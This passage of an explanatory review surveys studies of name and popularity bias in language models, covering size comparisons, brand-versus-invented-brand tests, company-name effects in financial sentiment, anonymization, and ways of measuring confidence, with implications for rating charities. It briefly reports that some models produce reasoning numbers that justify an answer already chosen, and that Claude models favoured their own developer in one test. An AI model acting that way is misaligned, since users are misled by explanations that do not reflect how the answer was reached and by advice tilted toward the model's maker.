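*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models that had completed that later training, from four families and with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The questions cover ten attributes: the populations of cities and countries, university enrollment, the heights of buildings and mountains, river length, stadium capacity, the heat of chili peppers, social media followers and the atomic numbers of chemical elements. It tested each pair in six wordings and both orders.

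The researchers also asked the models for each number separately, to check for contradictions. These were common. A model might give one university 30,000 students and another 20,000, yet pick the second when asked which has more. Ranking the items by the models' own numbers gave substantially more correct answers than asking the models to compare them directly. Many of the errors therefore can't come from missing knowledge, the usual explanation for poor answers about obscure things.

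The researchers also examined whether popularity influenced the choices, measuring it by Wikipedia page views instead of counts of training text. Their results are therefore about prominence, and only indirectly about pretraining exposure. This matters because they mostly selected the most viewed entities of each type, and Mozafari and colleagues found that page views are a poor guide to name frequency among organizations that are all frequently mentioned. If exposure is what influences the models, using page views probably makes its effect look smaller than it is. The selection also leaves out most rarely viewed entities.

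Popularity often points to the right answer, which makes its influence hard to detect. In the researchers' pairs, the more viewed item has the higher value 68% of the time for countries and 61% for universities. For chemical elements the figure is only 24%, because familiar elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are light. A model that always picked the more viewed country would score well above chance on population without using any information about population.

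Lehmann and colleagues dealt with this by selecting a *balanced and orthogonal subset* of the comparisons. They sorted every comparison by four yes-or-no questions:

- Is the larger item also the more viewed one?
- Does the larger item come first in the prompt?
- Is the larger item's name closer in meaning to words such as "largest" than the other name is?
- Do the model's own numbers put the two items in the right order?

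Four such questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. The researchers found the rarest combination and randomly kept the same number of comparisons from each of the others. If the rarest had 50 comparisons, they would keep 50 of each, or 800 in total. The resulting set is balanced, meaning that popularity points to the right answer exactly half the time, and orthogonal, meaning that it does so equally often whether or not the model's numbers are right and whichever item comes first. The method discards a lot of data. For Qwen3-32B, one of the largest models tested, it kept 4,128 of 23,709 answers about universities and only 90 of 4,704 about countries.

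### How much popularity matters

The researchers measured each influence with a *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = (share of correct answers when the clue points to the right item) / (share of correct answers when it points to the wrong item)

A ratio of 1 means the clue makes no difference. For popularity, the ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 across the models. An invented example with two models shows what this means for 200 balanced comparisons of universities.

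| | Correct when the more viewed university is larger | Correct when the more viewed university is smaller | Risk ratio | Picks the more viewed university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 66 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.10 | 106 of 200 |
| Model Y | 70 of 100 | 56 of 100 | 1.25 | 114 of 200 |

Both models answer 63% of questions correctly. Without a popularity bias, each would pick the more viewed university 100 times. Model X picks it 53% of the time and Model Y 57%, which would correspond to gaps of about 0.12 and 0.28 on the Bradley–Terry scale. A bias of this size could change the order of two organizations that a model would otherwise rate nearly equal, but it would rarely move a famous organization above one that the model would otherwise rate much higher. The analysis records only which item is more popular, not by how much, so the effect could be larger when one name is very well known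 and the other is almost unknown.

The order of the names mattered more than popularity. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position that model tended to choose. Closeness to words such as "largest" mattered least, with ratios of about 1.05 to 1.15. In the largest models, having the right numbers raised accuracy by a factor of about 1.5. Asking each question in both orders cancels the effect of order but not the effect of popularity.

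These ratios can't show whether popularity matters less in larger models, because they depend on how accurate a model is without the clue. A clue that raises accuracy from 50% to 60% gives a ratio of 1.2, while one that raises it from 80% to 90% gives a ratio of about 1.13, although both add ten points.

The popularity effect is also small enough that an unmeasured factor might explain it. The researchers estimated that such a factor could account for the popularity and word-association effects if it were related to both the clue and correct answers by ratios of roughly 1.1 to 1.6. One candidate, as with the countries, is the size of the gap between the two items. Pairs in which the more famous item is larger may have wider gaps, and the subset accounts for whether a model's numbers are in the right order but not how far apart they are.

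### Model size and written reasoning

Lehmann and colleagues next built a simple predictor that used only which item was viewed more, which was closer to words such as "largest", and which came first. It predicted the smallest models' choices better than those models' own numbers did. For the larger models, their own numbers were the better predictor, though the simple one stayed competitive.

Larger models did better partly because they used their numbers more selectively. They tended to follow their numbers when the two were far apart, when different wordings of the question produced similar numbers, and when the numbers were accurate. When their numbers were unreliable, they relied more often on popularity, order and word association. The smallest models made almost no such distinction. This helps explain why some models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave better numbers than much larger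 models but worse comparisons.

Letting a model write out its reasoning first reduced the problem further. In tests on three Qwen3 models, this raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. For the models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, the effects of popularity, order and word association all became negligible in the balanced subset, but for the smallest, with 1.7 billion, the popularity effect stayed about the same.

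However, the model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show how it decided. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 meters and Grand Colombier at 1,686. When it reasoned about which mountain is lower, it put Mount Davis at about 1,482 meters and Grand Colombier at about 1,547, and correctly chose Mount Davis, whose real height is 979 meters. In many other cases, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers that supported it. So a donor who reads a chatbot's explanation for preferring one charity can't assume the stated reasons produced the preference.

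### Which facts a model can retrieve

A model can compare two organizations on their merits only if it can retrieve the relevant facts about each. Gottesman and colleagues found that passages containing the fact itself are a better predictor of retrieval than mentions of the name alone. Merullo and colleagues, who used linear formulas to estimate name counts, found a similar pattern when they examined what makes those formulas work. They studied 25 types of fact, including where companies are headquartered and who runs them.

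For each type of fact, researchers fitted one formula that should lead from any subject to its answer, such as from a musician to an instrument. They tested each formula by using it to edit the model's internal activity. If the model outputs "trumpet" as Miles Davis's instrument, the right edit should change the output to "guitar." The share of edits that worked correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and the answer appeared together in the training data. The correlation was weaker with mentions of the subject alone (0.66) or of the answer alone (0.59).

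Above a certain number of joint mentions, the formulas worked almost every time. The threshold was an average of about 1,100 joint mentions per fact in GPT-J, 2,000 in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, and 4,400 in a 1-billion-parameter one. How early in training a model reached the threshold made no difference.

This suggests that a charity can be very famous while a model has little usable information about its results. A million mentions in fundraising appeals and news stories would give the model the charity's name and what it does, but few of those pages state what it achieves per dollar. The thresholds don't transfer to a single charity, because they are averages over whole types of fact. Models can also answer correctly without a working formula. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the formula worked in just 44% of tests and each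 star had appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average.

### When fame is a sensible guess

If a model lacks the relevant facts, going by fame may be the best it can do. Psychologists have studied this strategy in people for decades. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, call it the *recognition heuristic*: a person who recognizes only one of two objects infers that it has the higher value. They asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About two-thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. Every German had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio.

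How well the strategy works depends on its *recognition validity*:

α = R / (R + W)

R is the number of pairs in which the recognized object has the higher value, and W is the number in which it doesn't. For students at the University of Chicago judging German cities, α was about 0.8. The strategy can still fail badly on individual pairs. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) gives the example of Hong Kong, which people tend to think is larger than Chongqing because they know it better, although Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants.

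Recognition helps people judge which cities are larger because large cities get more coverage, and people recognize the names they read. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted the articles in the *Chicago Tribune* that mentioned each large German city. The number of articles correlated at 0.70 with the city's population and at 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who recognized it. Population and recognition correlated at only 0.60. Essen and Dortmund, for example, are large but get little coverage, and few Americans had heard of them. Goldstein and Gigerenzer also expected rich universities to appear in the news more often, so that name recognition would give some indication of their endowments, which are often confidential. Training text plays the same role for a language model as a newspaper does for its readers.

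Repetition can also influence people's judgments when it carries no information. Goldstein and Gigerenzer showed 16 Munich residents the names of American cities, many of them unfamiliar, in four laboratory sessions over about a month. In the last session, when participants compared a city they knew only from the experiment with one they had never seen, they judged the repeated city to be larger 74% of the time. On questions repeated from the first session, their accuracy fell from 75% to 71%. The sample was small, and the fall in accuracy was only just statistically significant.

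A language model's situation differs slightly, because both names usually appear in its training data and only their frequency differs. *The recognition heuristic*, a 2011 review by the same two researchers, describes a related strategy, the *fluency heuristic*, in which a person who recognizes both names picks the one she recognizes faster. This is a closer parallel to a model that favors the more frequent name.

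### From size to charity effectiveness

Fame is useful only when it is related to the attribute in question. For Swiss cities, recognition has a validity of 0.86 for population but 0.51, almost exactly chance, for distance from the center of the country. People seem to notice the difference: according to the 2011 review, their answers agreed with the recognition heuristic 89% of the time for population but only 54% for distance. The experiments on size don't show whether language models make a similar adjustment when a question moves from size to quality.

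Fame can predict both quality and size. In one study that the review describes, German amateur tennis players recognized only about half the men in the 2004 Wimbledon singles. Picking the more widely recognized player correctly predicted the winner in 72% of matches, compared with 66% to 69% for official rankings and the tournament's seeding. This works because winning matches gets a player into the news.

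The link between fame and quality is probably much weaker for charities. Donors rarely see what their money achieves, so a charity can become famous without being especially effective. GiveWell's recommendations draw attention to only a few effective charities. Nobody in this literature has measured recognition validity for charity effectiveness, so it could be above or below one half.

The difference would matter a great deal to someone who relied on fame. Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine a student who recognizes 50 of 100 cities and has to pick the larger of each pair. In about half of the pairs she recognizes exactly one city, in a quarter she recognizes both, and in a quarter neither. Her expected score is

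0.505 · α + 0.2475 · β + 0.2475 · ½

where β is her accuracy when she recognizes both. With α at 0.8 and β at 0.6, she scores 68%. Her sister, who recognizes all 100 cities but is no better at comparing them, scores only 60%. If the same student judged charities and fame were unrelated to effectiveness (α = 0.5), her score would fall to 52%. If the famous charity were the better one in only 40% of pairs, she would score 47% and would do better to toss a coin.

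The result also depends on which charities are compared. Even if famous charities were somewhat better on average, they might not be better in the pairs a researcher tests. According to the review, the recognition heuristic works only when the pairs are representative of the whole group. Pairing GiveWell's recommendations with household names doesn't give a representative sample, because it deliberately includes highly cost-effective charities, many of them little known. A model that goes by fame would do worse on these pairs than on charities drawn at random.

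Direct knowledge can override fame. People recognize Bernard Madoff's name, but they don't conclude that he was a reputable money manager, because they know he ran a huge investment fraud. Models are therefore probably at greater risk of relying on fame when they rate charities that are widely mentioned but rarely examined.

Applying these findings to judgments of quality is an extrapolation. Lehmann and colleagues warn that theirs may not carry over to attributes that aren't numbers. *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* argues that, even for people, it is hard to know how far results from city-size experiments generalize to less certain situations. Choices between identical products under different brand names would test quality judgments more directly.

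The bias could be weaker for quality than for size if models have learned specific opinions about an organization from reviews, evaluations or news reports and rely on those instead of its fame. But it could also be stronger, because the larger models relied on popularity and similar clues mainly when their own numbers were unreliable, and a model probably has no reliable estimate of cost-effectiveness for most charities. Written reasoning helped when a model could recall two enrollment figures and compare them, but few charities have a published figure for the good that an extra dollar does.

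## Experiments that change or hide the name

If a model consistently prefers one of two moisturizers with the same ingredients, price and customer ratings, the likely reason is its name or its position in the list. Researchers can rule out position by shuffling the list. Most published tests cover consumer brands and publicly traded companies, not charities.

### One real brand among nine invented ones

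In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested real brands against invented ones. They showed GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a list of ten skincare products, nine of them from invented brands, and asked which one to recommend to a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin. GPT-4o-mini had made up the invented names, such as "PureGlow Essence" and "SunGuardia", and the researchers had discarded any that returned more than 100 Google results or that a model seemed to know something about. The tenth brand was CeraVe, Paula's Choice or EltaMD, depending on the product. All ten products had the same active ingredients and price, 4.5 stars and 5,000 reviews.

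A model that ignored names would pick the real brand about 10% of the time. The three models picked it in all 670 valid trials, in English and in Chinese, for moisturizers, exfoliants, sunscreens and cleansers. A smaller run with USB cables (Anker) and AA batteries (Duracell) gave the same result, so the preference for the real brand doesn't depend on products whose quality is hard to judge before buying.

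*Global is good, local is bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024) had already reported a milder version of this effect, in which language models favored global brands over local ones in categories such as shoes and clothing. Chu and Hou later measured how much better a rival has to look before models choose it over the brand they favor.

An invented brand needs only a small advantage to beat the real one. When the two had identical data, the invented brand won only 4% to 6% of the time. That is a gap of about 3 on the Bradley–Terry scale, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for the popularity effect in Lehmann and colleagues' size questions. But with a rating advantage of about 0.1 stars, the smallest tested, the invented brand won 64% of the time. Linear interpolation between these two results puts the even split at 0.075 stars. The same calculation for price and review count puts it at a 7.3% discount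 or 1.6 times as many reviews. When the invented product was clearly better all round, the models chose the real brand in 3% of trials.

The experiment shows that a small visible difference can overcome a famous name, but not that the name is worth 0.075 stars. The invented brand's success jumped at the smallest advantage and then barely rose, to 77% at the next level and 75% at the two after that. A model that responded to any difference in stars, whatever its size, would produce this pattern. If Chu and Hou had started with an advantage of 0.01 stars, a similar jump would have put the even split below 0.01.

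The three models also differed a lot. With a 0.1-star rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Its win rate with Claude leveled off at 42.5% however large the advantage became, so the experiment found no rating advantage at which it won half the time.

Some marketing language worked nearly as well as better data. When Chu and Hou added a made-up clinical trial to the invented brand's description and left everything else equal, the brand won 73% of the time. With a warning about limited stock, it won only 12% of the time. A small charity that cites a trial on its web page might therefore beat a well-known one, even if the trial is made up.

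### How a name can always win and explain 1.2%

In another experiment, Chu and Hou varied the brand, product data and list position together and had the models rank ten products. The product data (ratings, price and reviews) explained 82.4% of the variance in rank, position explained 6.5%, and brand explained 1.2%. The average ranks show how this result is compatible with the 670 wins out of 670.

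| Average rank out of 10 | Strong product data | Medium product data | Weak product data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real brand | 1.00 | 1.50 | 9.61 |
| Invented brand | 1.00 | 5.62 | 9.98 |

When a product has data of medium strength, using its real name raises it by about four places. The real name has no effect when the data already puts the product first, and very little when the data puts it near the bottom. Changing the data from strong to weak lowers a product by about nine places under either name.

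The share of variance that a factor explains also depends on which cases the researchers include. Chu and Hou made the product data vary widely, so the data accounts for most of the variation in rank. If every product had had the same data, as in the 670 trials, the name would have accounted for nearly all the variation.

For charities, the size of the effect depends on what the donor supplies. A donor who types in only two names gives the model no data to compare, which is close to the situation in the 670 trials. Pasting in two evaluations with very different cost-effectiveness figures is closer to the conditions in the strong and weak columns of the table.

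In cancer drug research, too, names seem to matter most in unclear cases. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, had Claude pick the 20 most promising drug targets from 100 genes, once with the genes' names and once with codes in their place. The two lists shared 90% of their picks for a type of leukemia where the data pointed strongly to a few genes, but only 75% for glioblastoma, a brain cancer with much weaker signals. In the glioblastoma test, the well-known gene PTEN rose from 15th to 3rd when Claude could see its name. Each comparison was a single run, so ordinary variation between answers may account for part of the difference.

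### Known against unknown, or frequent against rare

These results don't show that more mentions lead to a higher rating. CeraVe presumably appears in training text many thousands of times and SunGuardia never, so the experiment compares only two levels of frequency. The models have also learned a great deal about CeraVe besides its name. Chu and Hou acknowledge that what they call brand includes product lines, endorsements and consumer opinion, and they leave it to later work to separate the effect of frequency from the effect of this knowledge.

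The models might have had no preference for CeraVe and only avoided names they had never seen. Chu and Hou offer two arguments against this explanation. If models strongly penalized unknown names, an invented brand would need a large advantage to win, but a small one was enough. A general penalty should also protect every real brand equally, yet Anker was harder to beat than Duracell. With the smallest rating advantage, invented cable brands won 43% of the time and invented battery brands 67%.

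The low threshold rules out a strong penalty but not a mild one. A mild penalty would decide ties but be outweighed by better data, which is consistent with how the models behaved. The difference between Anker and Duracell is also weak evidence, because the brands were tested on different products, cables and batteries, against different invented rivals. Chu and Hou suggest that Anker may have a stronger presence in training data, but they did not count either name, and Duracell is decades older.

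Their preliminary checks hint that the degree of familiarity made little difference. Before the experiment, they asked the models for their top five brands in each category. In English, every real brand they later used appeared in every list. In Chinese, EltaMD appeared in at most 20% of the sunscreen lists, yet it won every Chinese trial. Perhaps recognition alone is enough to beat an invented name. Or the degree of familiarity may matter, but this test can't show it because no brand can do better than win every trial.

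Showing a graded effect requires several real names with different frequencies. Personal names offer a loose parallel. All the models in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) favored more popular names when choosing between people. A first name has no products or accounts behind it, so this preference is closer to an effect of frequency itself. But names also suggest age and background, and the same models favored names associated with women, older people and white people.

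### Newer models and real product pages

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, repeated the test on more recent models, with material closer to what a chatbot reads when it searches the web. They used 24 shopping questions from the Italian market, covering sport, fashion and beauty, insurance, and travel. For each question, they gave five product pages from brands' own websites to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and DeepSeek-V3.2, and asked each model for a ranking.

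The researchers altered only one page in each set, one that had ranked near the middle in a trial run so that it could move either way. They blanked out every name on it, including the brand, product, technologies and web address, then filled the blanks with either the original names or others. The same page ranked significantly lower under an invented brand. The preference for known names therefore extends to newer models, and from lists of identical products to pages that differ in many ways at once, as charities' descriptions do.

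Monaco and colleagues also rewrote pages in styles that marketers recommend for attracting chatbots, without changing the facts, and this made almost no difference. Chu and Hou's made-up clinical trial succeeded, but it added a new claim. Models may respond much more to what a page claims than to how well it is written.

Replacing one real brand with a better-known one could give a graded comparison, but the new name may not fit the product. Monaco and colleagues found signs that models also rate a page lower when its brand and product don't belong together. Likewise, a description of malaria nets under the name of a famous animal shelter would look wrong for reasons unrelated to fame.

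A known name can help only if it reaches the model. Many chatbots first search for a few documents and then answer from those. Chu and Hou built a simple version in which the search compared each description's wording with the question. The real brand's description ranked 8.5th out of ten on average, so when the search passed on only five descriptions and no rival had added marketing claims, the real brand's description never reached the models. When the search passed on all ten, the models picked the real brand every time. Commercial search systems are more complex, so these figures may not carry over, but a famous charity could lose its advantage in the same way.

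### Swapping one real company for another

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, compared real companies with each other, using 1,200 names and 16 open models. They wrote about 1,000 sentences for each of four tasks: judging sentiment, financial risk, legal violations, and the quality of a product or service. They put every company's name into every sentence and had the models label the resulting sentences.

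Each sentence contains enough information to determine the right label. One example says that country X's funding claims collapsed when partners asked for verification, so the label should be "not credible" whichever country X is. A label that changes with the name is therefore a mistake. Choosing CeraVe over an unknown brand with identical data is less clearly a mistake, because a long track record may be a sensible tiebreaker.

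A company's score measures, in standard deviations, how much more favorable its labels are than the average company's in the same sentences. Google scored highest at +0.82, followed by Microsoft, Coca-Cola and LVMH. Among the lowest were Venezuela's state oil company PDVSA (−0.59), Zimbabwe Defence Industries (−0.54) and TEPCO (−0.28), the Japanese operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant.

The top of this list is consistent with a rating effect, but TEPCO doesn't fit. The Fukushima disaster made the company known around the world, yet its name lowers the labels. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that TEPCO and PDVSA score low because of widely reported controversies in the training data. That would agree with Ceron and colleagues' finding that the models' stances on political issues closely matched the balance of opinion in the training text.

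Fame alone also wouldn't explain how the scores differ by task. Financial companies got better labels than average for service quality but worse ones for legal violations. If being well known simply made a company look good, it should help on both. Western companies did better on average than those from the Global South, at 0.045 against −0.023. Possible causes include name frequency, since English-language text probably mentions Western companies more, as well as wealth, political reputation and the companies' actual records.

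These scores don't show how often a name changes a label. The sentences already make the answer clear, so a name may change a model's probabilities only slightly. That slight change can still be a large part of a standard deviation if most names change the probabilities even less. The list of companies came from GPT-5.1, so it includes only companies that a leading model could name and probably misses most little-known ones. Elbouanani and colleagues did not compare the scores with name counts. That comparison, controlling for region, industry and scandal, would provide a graded test of name frequency, which invented brands can't provide.

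The name effects had an average size of 0.105 in the bigger models and 0.076 in the smaller ones, so there is little reason to expect scale alone to remove them.

A company's name can also affect a model's answer because that company built the model. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models for the probability that an "AI bubble" would burst within five years, and varied which AI company the prompt mentioned investing in. Three Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their own developer. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no such preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly higher probability when the company was Google. Fame can't explain these differences between models, because a company is equally famous whichever model someone asks.

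### Adding a company's name to its own results

Instead of swapping names, researchers can leave a text unchanged and tell the model, or not tell it, which company the text is about. Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, did this with about 10,000 summaries of financial results from companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Seven models rated each summary from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company's name in the prompt and once without. The researchers define company-specific bias as

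β = score with the name − score without the name

If a model rates a summary 4 with the name and 3 without it, β is +1. The table uses the study's counts for each value of β.

| Model | Name raised the score | No change | Name lowered the score | Average β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 82.2% | 4.8% | +0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.7% | 67.4% | 16.9% | −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 83.7% | 8.8% | −0.01 |
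| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.3% | 88.5% | 4.2% | +0.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 87.0% | 4.5% | +0.04 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.0% | 80.7% | 16.2% | −0.14 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.1% | 97.2% | 1.7% | −0.02 |

In most models, the name changed between a tenth and a fifth of the scores, nearly always by one point. Some of these changes may be random, since a model can rate the same text differently on two occasions and Nakagawa and colleagues don't describe repeating any prompt. Random changes should raise scores about as often as they lower them, as happened with GPT-3.5. The name mostly raised GPT-4o's scores and mostly lowered Claude 3 Haiku's, and both results are too lopsided to be random. Since the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on the same companies, showing a name doesn't generally make models more favorable.

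The average β matters less for the question of fame than whether β is higher for well-known companies. Nakagawa and colleagues didn't measure name frequency, but they compared the size of the companies whose scores rose with the size of those whose scores fell. In six of the seven models, the companies that gained were larger on average, as expected from a rating effect. The difference was slight for four of the six, between 0.02 and 0.12 on an index of company size. It was 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.63 for Qwen2-7B, though only 52 of Qwen2-7B's scores changed.

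GPT-3.5 was the exception, because the companies it marked up were 0.22 smaller than the ones it marked down, although the study's text says that this model is biased against small companies. For GPT-4o, the companies that gained differed more in recent stock returns (0.33) than in size (0.12). This would make sense if the name led the model to use what it had learned about the company's good performance, so that the effect did not depend only on how often the name appeared in its training data.

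If names gave the models useful information, the companies they favored should have done better on the stock market afterward. Of the seven models, only GPT-3.5 showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level over the next 60 trading days. Its favored companies beat the others by 1.4 percentage points.

### When general knowledge distracts a model from the text

When a text names a company, a language model's answer may reflect its training data about the company rather than the text. Glasserman and Lin (2023) call this the *distraction effect* in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*. Their example is the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow", which contains neither good nor bad news and should be rated neutral. A model trained on text showing that 2019 was a good year for Google may rate the headline as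 good news.

They distinguish this from *look-ahead bias*, in which the model's training text covers what happened next. If that text includes reports that those earnings were poor, the model may call the headline bad news and seem to have predicted the fall in the share price. A researcher who tests a model on old headlines can therefore get results that nobody could have achieved at the time.

To measure the two together, Glasserman and Lin replaced company names in headlines, and product names that would identify a company, such as Xbox, with "Blahblahblah". GPT-3.5 judged whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price, both with and without the names. They then calculated the return from buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news.

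In the years that the model's training text covers, trading on the anonymized headlines was more profitable than trading on the originals, even though look-ahead bias should favor the originals. For companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, the anonymized headlines produced an average return of 13.84 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per day, against 10.74 for the originals. (The study's text gives the difference as 4.37, but that is the difference between the standard deviations.) In a broader set of companies, the figures were 30.97 and 25.08, though that difference could more easily be due to chance. Glasserman and Lin conclude that the model's general knowledge reduced returns more than its knowledge of the future raised them.

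The names also led to some costly mistakes. For the S&P 500 headlines, trades lost an average of 138 basis points when the model was wrong with the company's name but neutral without it, and 91 basis points in the reverse case.

For headlines written after GPT-3.5's training data ended, look-ahead bias isn't possible but distraction still is. Hiding the name again seemed to help for the S&P 500, with returns of 12.23 basis points compared with 6.07 for the original headlines. In the broader set, the original headlines did better. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. If both are real, they suggest that distraction is a problem mainly for large companies, which a model has learned the most about. A donor who asks a model to judge a famous charity's annual report could have the same problem, because the model might judge the charity's reputation instead.

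Cuccarese ran a comparable test on a more recent model in 2026. He gave Claude financial ratios for about 500 companies in the S&P 500, labeled with either their ticker symbols or codes, and asked for the 20 best-value stocks. On average, 7 of the 20 picks differed between the two versions. He attributes this to brand recognition, but the stocks that most consistently rose when the tickers were shown were the health insurers Elevance and Cigna, which are far from the most famous companies in the index. He also doesn't report how much the picks differ between two runs that both hide the tickers, so an unknown share of the seven may be due to chance.

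### What hiding the name removes

Information about a company from training data can also help a model interpret a text. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. At a struggling retailer, the news suggests worsening trouble, while at a very profitable technology company it may reflect careful cost control. If a researcher replaces the name and the number with placeholders, the two announcements become the same sentence, and the model lacks the information to determine which reading is right.

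Wu and colleagues measured this loss with transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts. GPT-4o-mini estimated from each transcript how likely the company's credit rating was to fall within a year. The main test used only transcripts from after the model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorized the outcomes. They anonymized the transcripts in two ways, one using a standard program that replaces names, numbers, dates and places with labels, and the other using a language model that also rephrases the text.

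The model's estimates predicted downgrades better from the original transcripts than from the anonymized versions. With the originals, a one-standard-deviation rise in the estimate was associated with a 6.1-percentage-point higher chance of an actual downgrade. With the two kinds of anonymized text, the figures were 4.7 and 4.9 points. The estimates from the anonymized text added no detectable information to those from the originals.

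Wu and colleagues' finding that models do better with the original texts appears to conflict with Glasserman and Lin's results. Part of the explanation may be that earnings calls are long and full of details that need context to interpret, but Wu and colleagues also found that original texts did better with news headlines. Their main results for calls and headlines come from newer models and texts written after the training cutoff, while Glasserman and Lin's clearest results come from GPT-3.5 and older headlines. The finding that names carry useful information therefore probably applies better to current models, though distraction could still outweigh that benefit for the most famous companies.

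Much of the loss comes from hiding numbers, which a test of fame doesn't require. When Wu and colleagues hid the names of companies, people and places but kept numbers and dates, the figure was 5.8 points, close to the 6.1 for the full text. It was also 5.8 when they hid the numbers but kept the names of companies and people. Either kind of detail seems to supply most of the missing context, so a researcher who hides a charity's name but keeps its budget and results will probably lose little.

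Those details may reveal the name, however. After the standard program had removed names, numbers, dates and places, GPT-4o-mini could still identify 67% of the companies. The method that also rephrases the text, which Engelberg and colleagues developed and call *entity neutering*, cut this to 9%. One language model removes clues and rewrites the text until another can no longer recognize the company. According to a seminar abstract from the Universidad de Chile, they applied it to more than 500,000 financial news articles, after which models identified the companies no more often than by chance. The sentiment that models found in the original and neutered articles agreed over 90% of the time. So for most news articles, as for most of Nakagawa and colleagues' summaries, hiding the name does not change the model's judgment.

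Hiding a name can also change a model's judgments for reasons unrelated to fame. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate ten kinds of credit risk in the original and anonymized transcripts, and it was generally more pessimistic about the anonymized ones. With the standard program, the risk scores for cash flow, debt and liquidity rose by about three to four percentage points. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) measured whether models lean toward buying or selling when the evidence is balanced. Removing the company's name brought Llama 4 Scout closer to neutral, but two other models that had been nearly neutral began to lean toward buying.

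When a researcher hides a famous charity's name, its score could fall because the model rates all anonymous charities lower. If the scores of obscure charities fall by the same amount, fame isn't the cause. Only a larger fall for the famous charities would point to their names, and the cause could still be information about them in the training data rather than how often their names appear there.

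## How firmly models judge large and small organizations

Researchers can swap or hide an organization's name to test whether the name makes a model's verdict more favorable. They also need to measure how firm the verdict is to detect a confidence effect, in which a name that is common in training data makes the verdict firmer, whether favorable or unfavorable.

### Four things called confidence

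Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least four different measurements:

- *Repeatability* is how often a model gives the same verdict when someone asks the same question again.
- *Token probability* is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer, such as 0.9 for "buy" and 0.1 for "sell".
- *Stated certainty* is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.
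- *Willingness to answer* is how often the model gives a verdict at all, instead of replying that it doesn't know enough.

A famous name could raise one of these without raising the others. Repeatability depends on both token probability and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable word, so even a 51% preference for "buy" would look perfectly repeatable. At 0.6, a 60% preference produces "buy" about 66% of the time.

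Stated certainty appears to be a poor substitute for token probability. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the two on PopQA, a set of factual questions about popular and obscure entities. When a question that a model answered correctly was paired with one that it answered wrongly, token probability was higher for the correct answer 83% of the time, while stated certainty was higher only 65% of the time. Reasoning models did slightly better on both measures (88% and 68%). So a chatbot's remark that it is "90% sure" about a charity is a less reliable guide to whether it is right than its token probabilities, which users usually can't see.

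### Equal evidence for buying and selling

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, measured how consistently six models judged 427 American companies. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, make up reasons to buy and reasons to sell each company's shares, each with a predicted price change of 5%, up or down. The models were given equal numbers of reasons on both sides and had to answer "buy" or "sell". Because the evidence was balanced, a consistent answer probably came from what the model had already learned about the company.

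The researchers repeated the question ten times per company, shuffling the order of the evidence, and calculated

score = |number of buys − number of sells| / 10

The vertical bars mean that the score ignores the sign of the difference, so it measures how consistent the verdicts were but not which way they went. A signed score, which keeps the direction, gives different results:

| Verdicts in ten trials | Lee and colleagues' score | Signed score |
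|---|---|---|
| 9 buy, 1 sell | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| 5 buy, 5 sell | 0 | 0 |
| 1 buy, 9 sell | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Lee and colleagues sorted the companies into four equal groups by market capitalization, the total value of a company's shares. These are the average scores:

| Model | Smallest companies | Second smallest | Second largest | Largest companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
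| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

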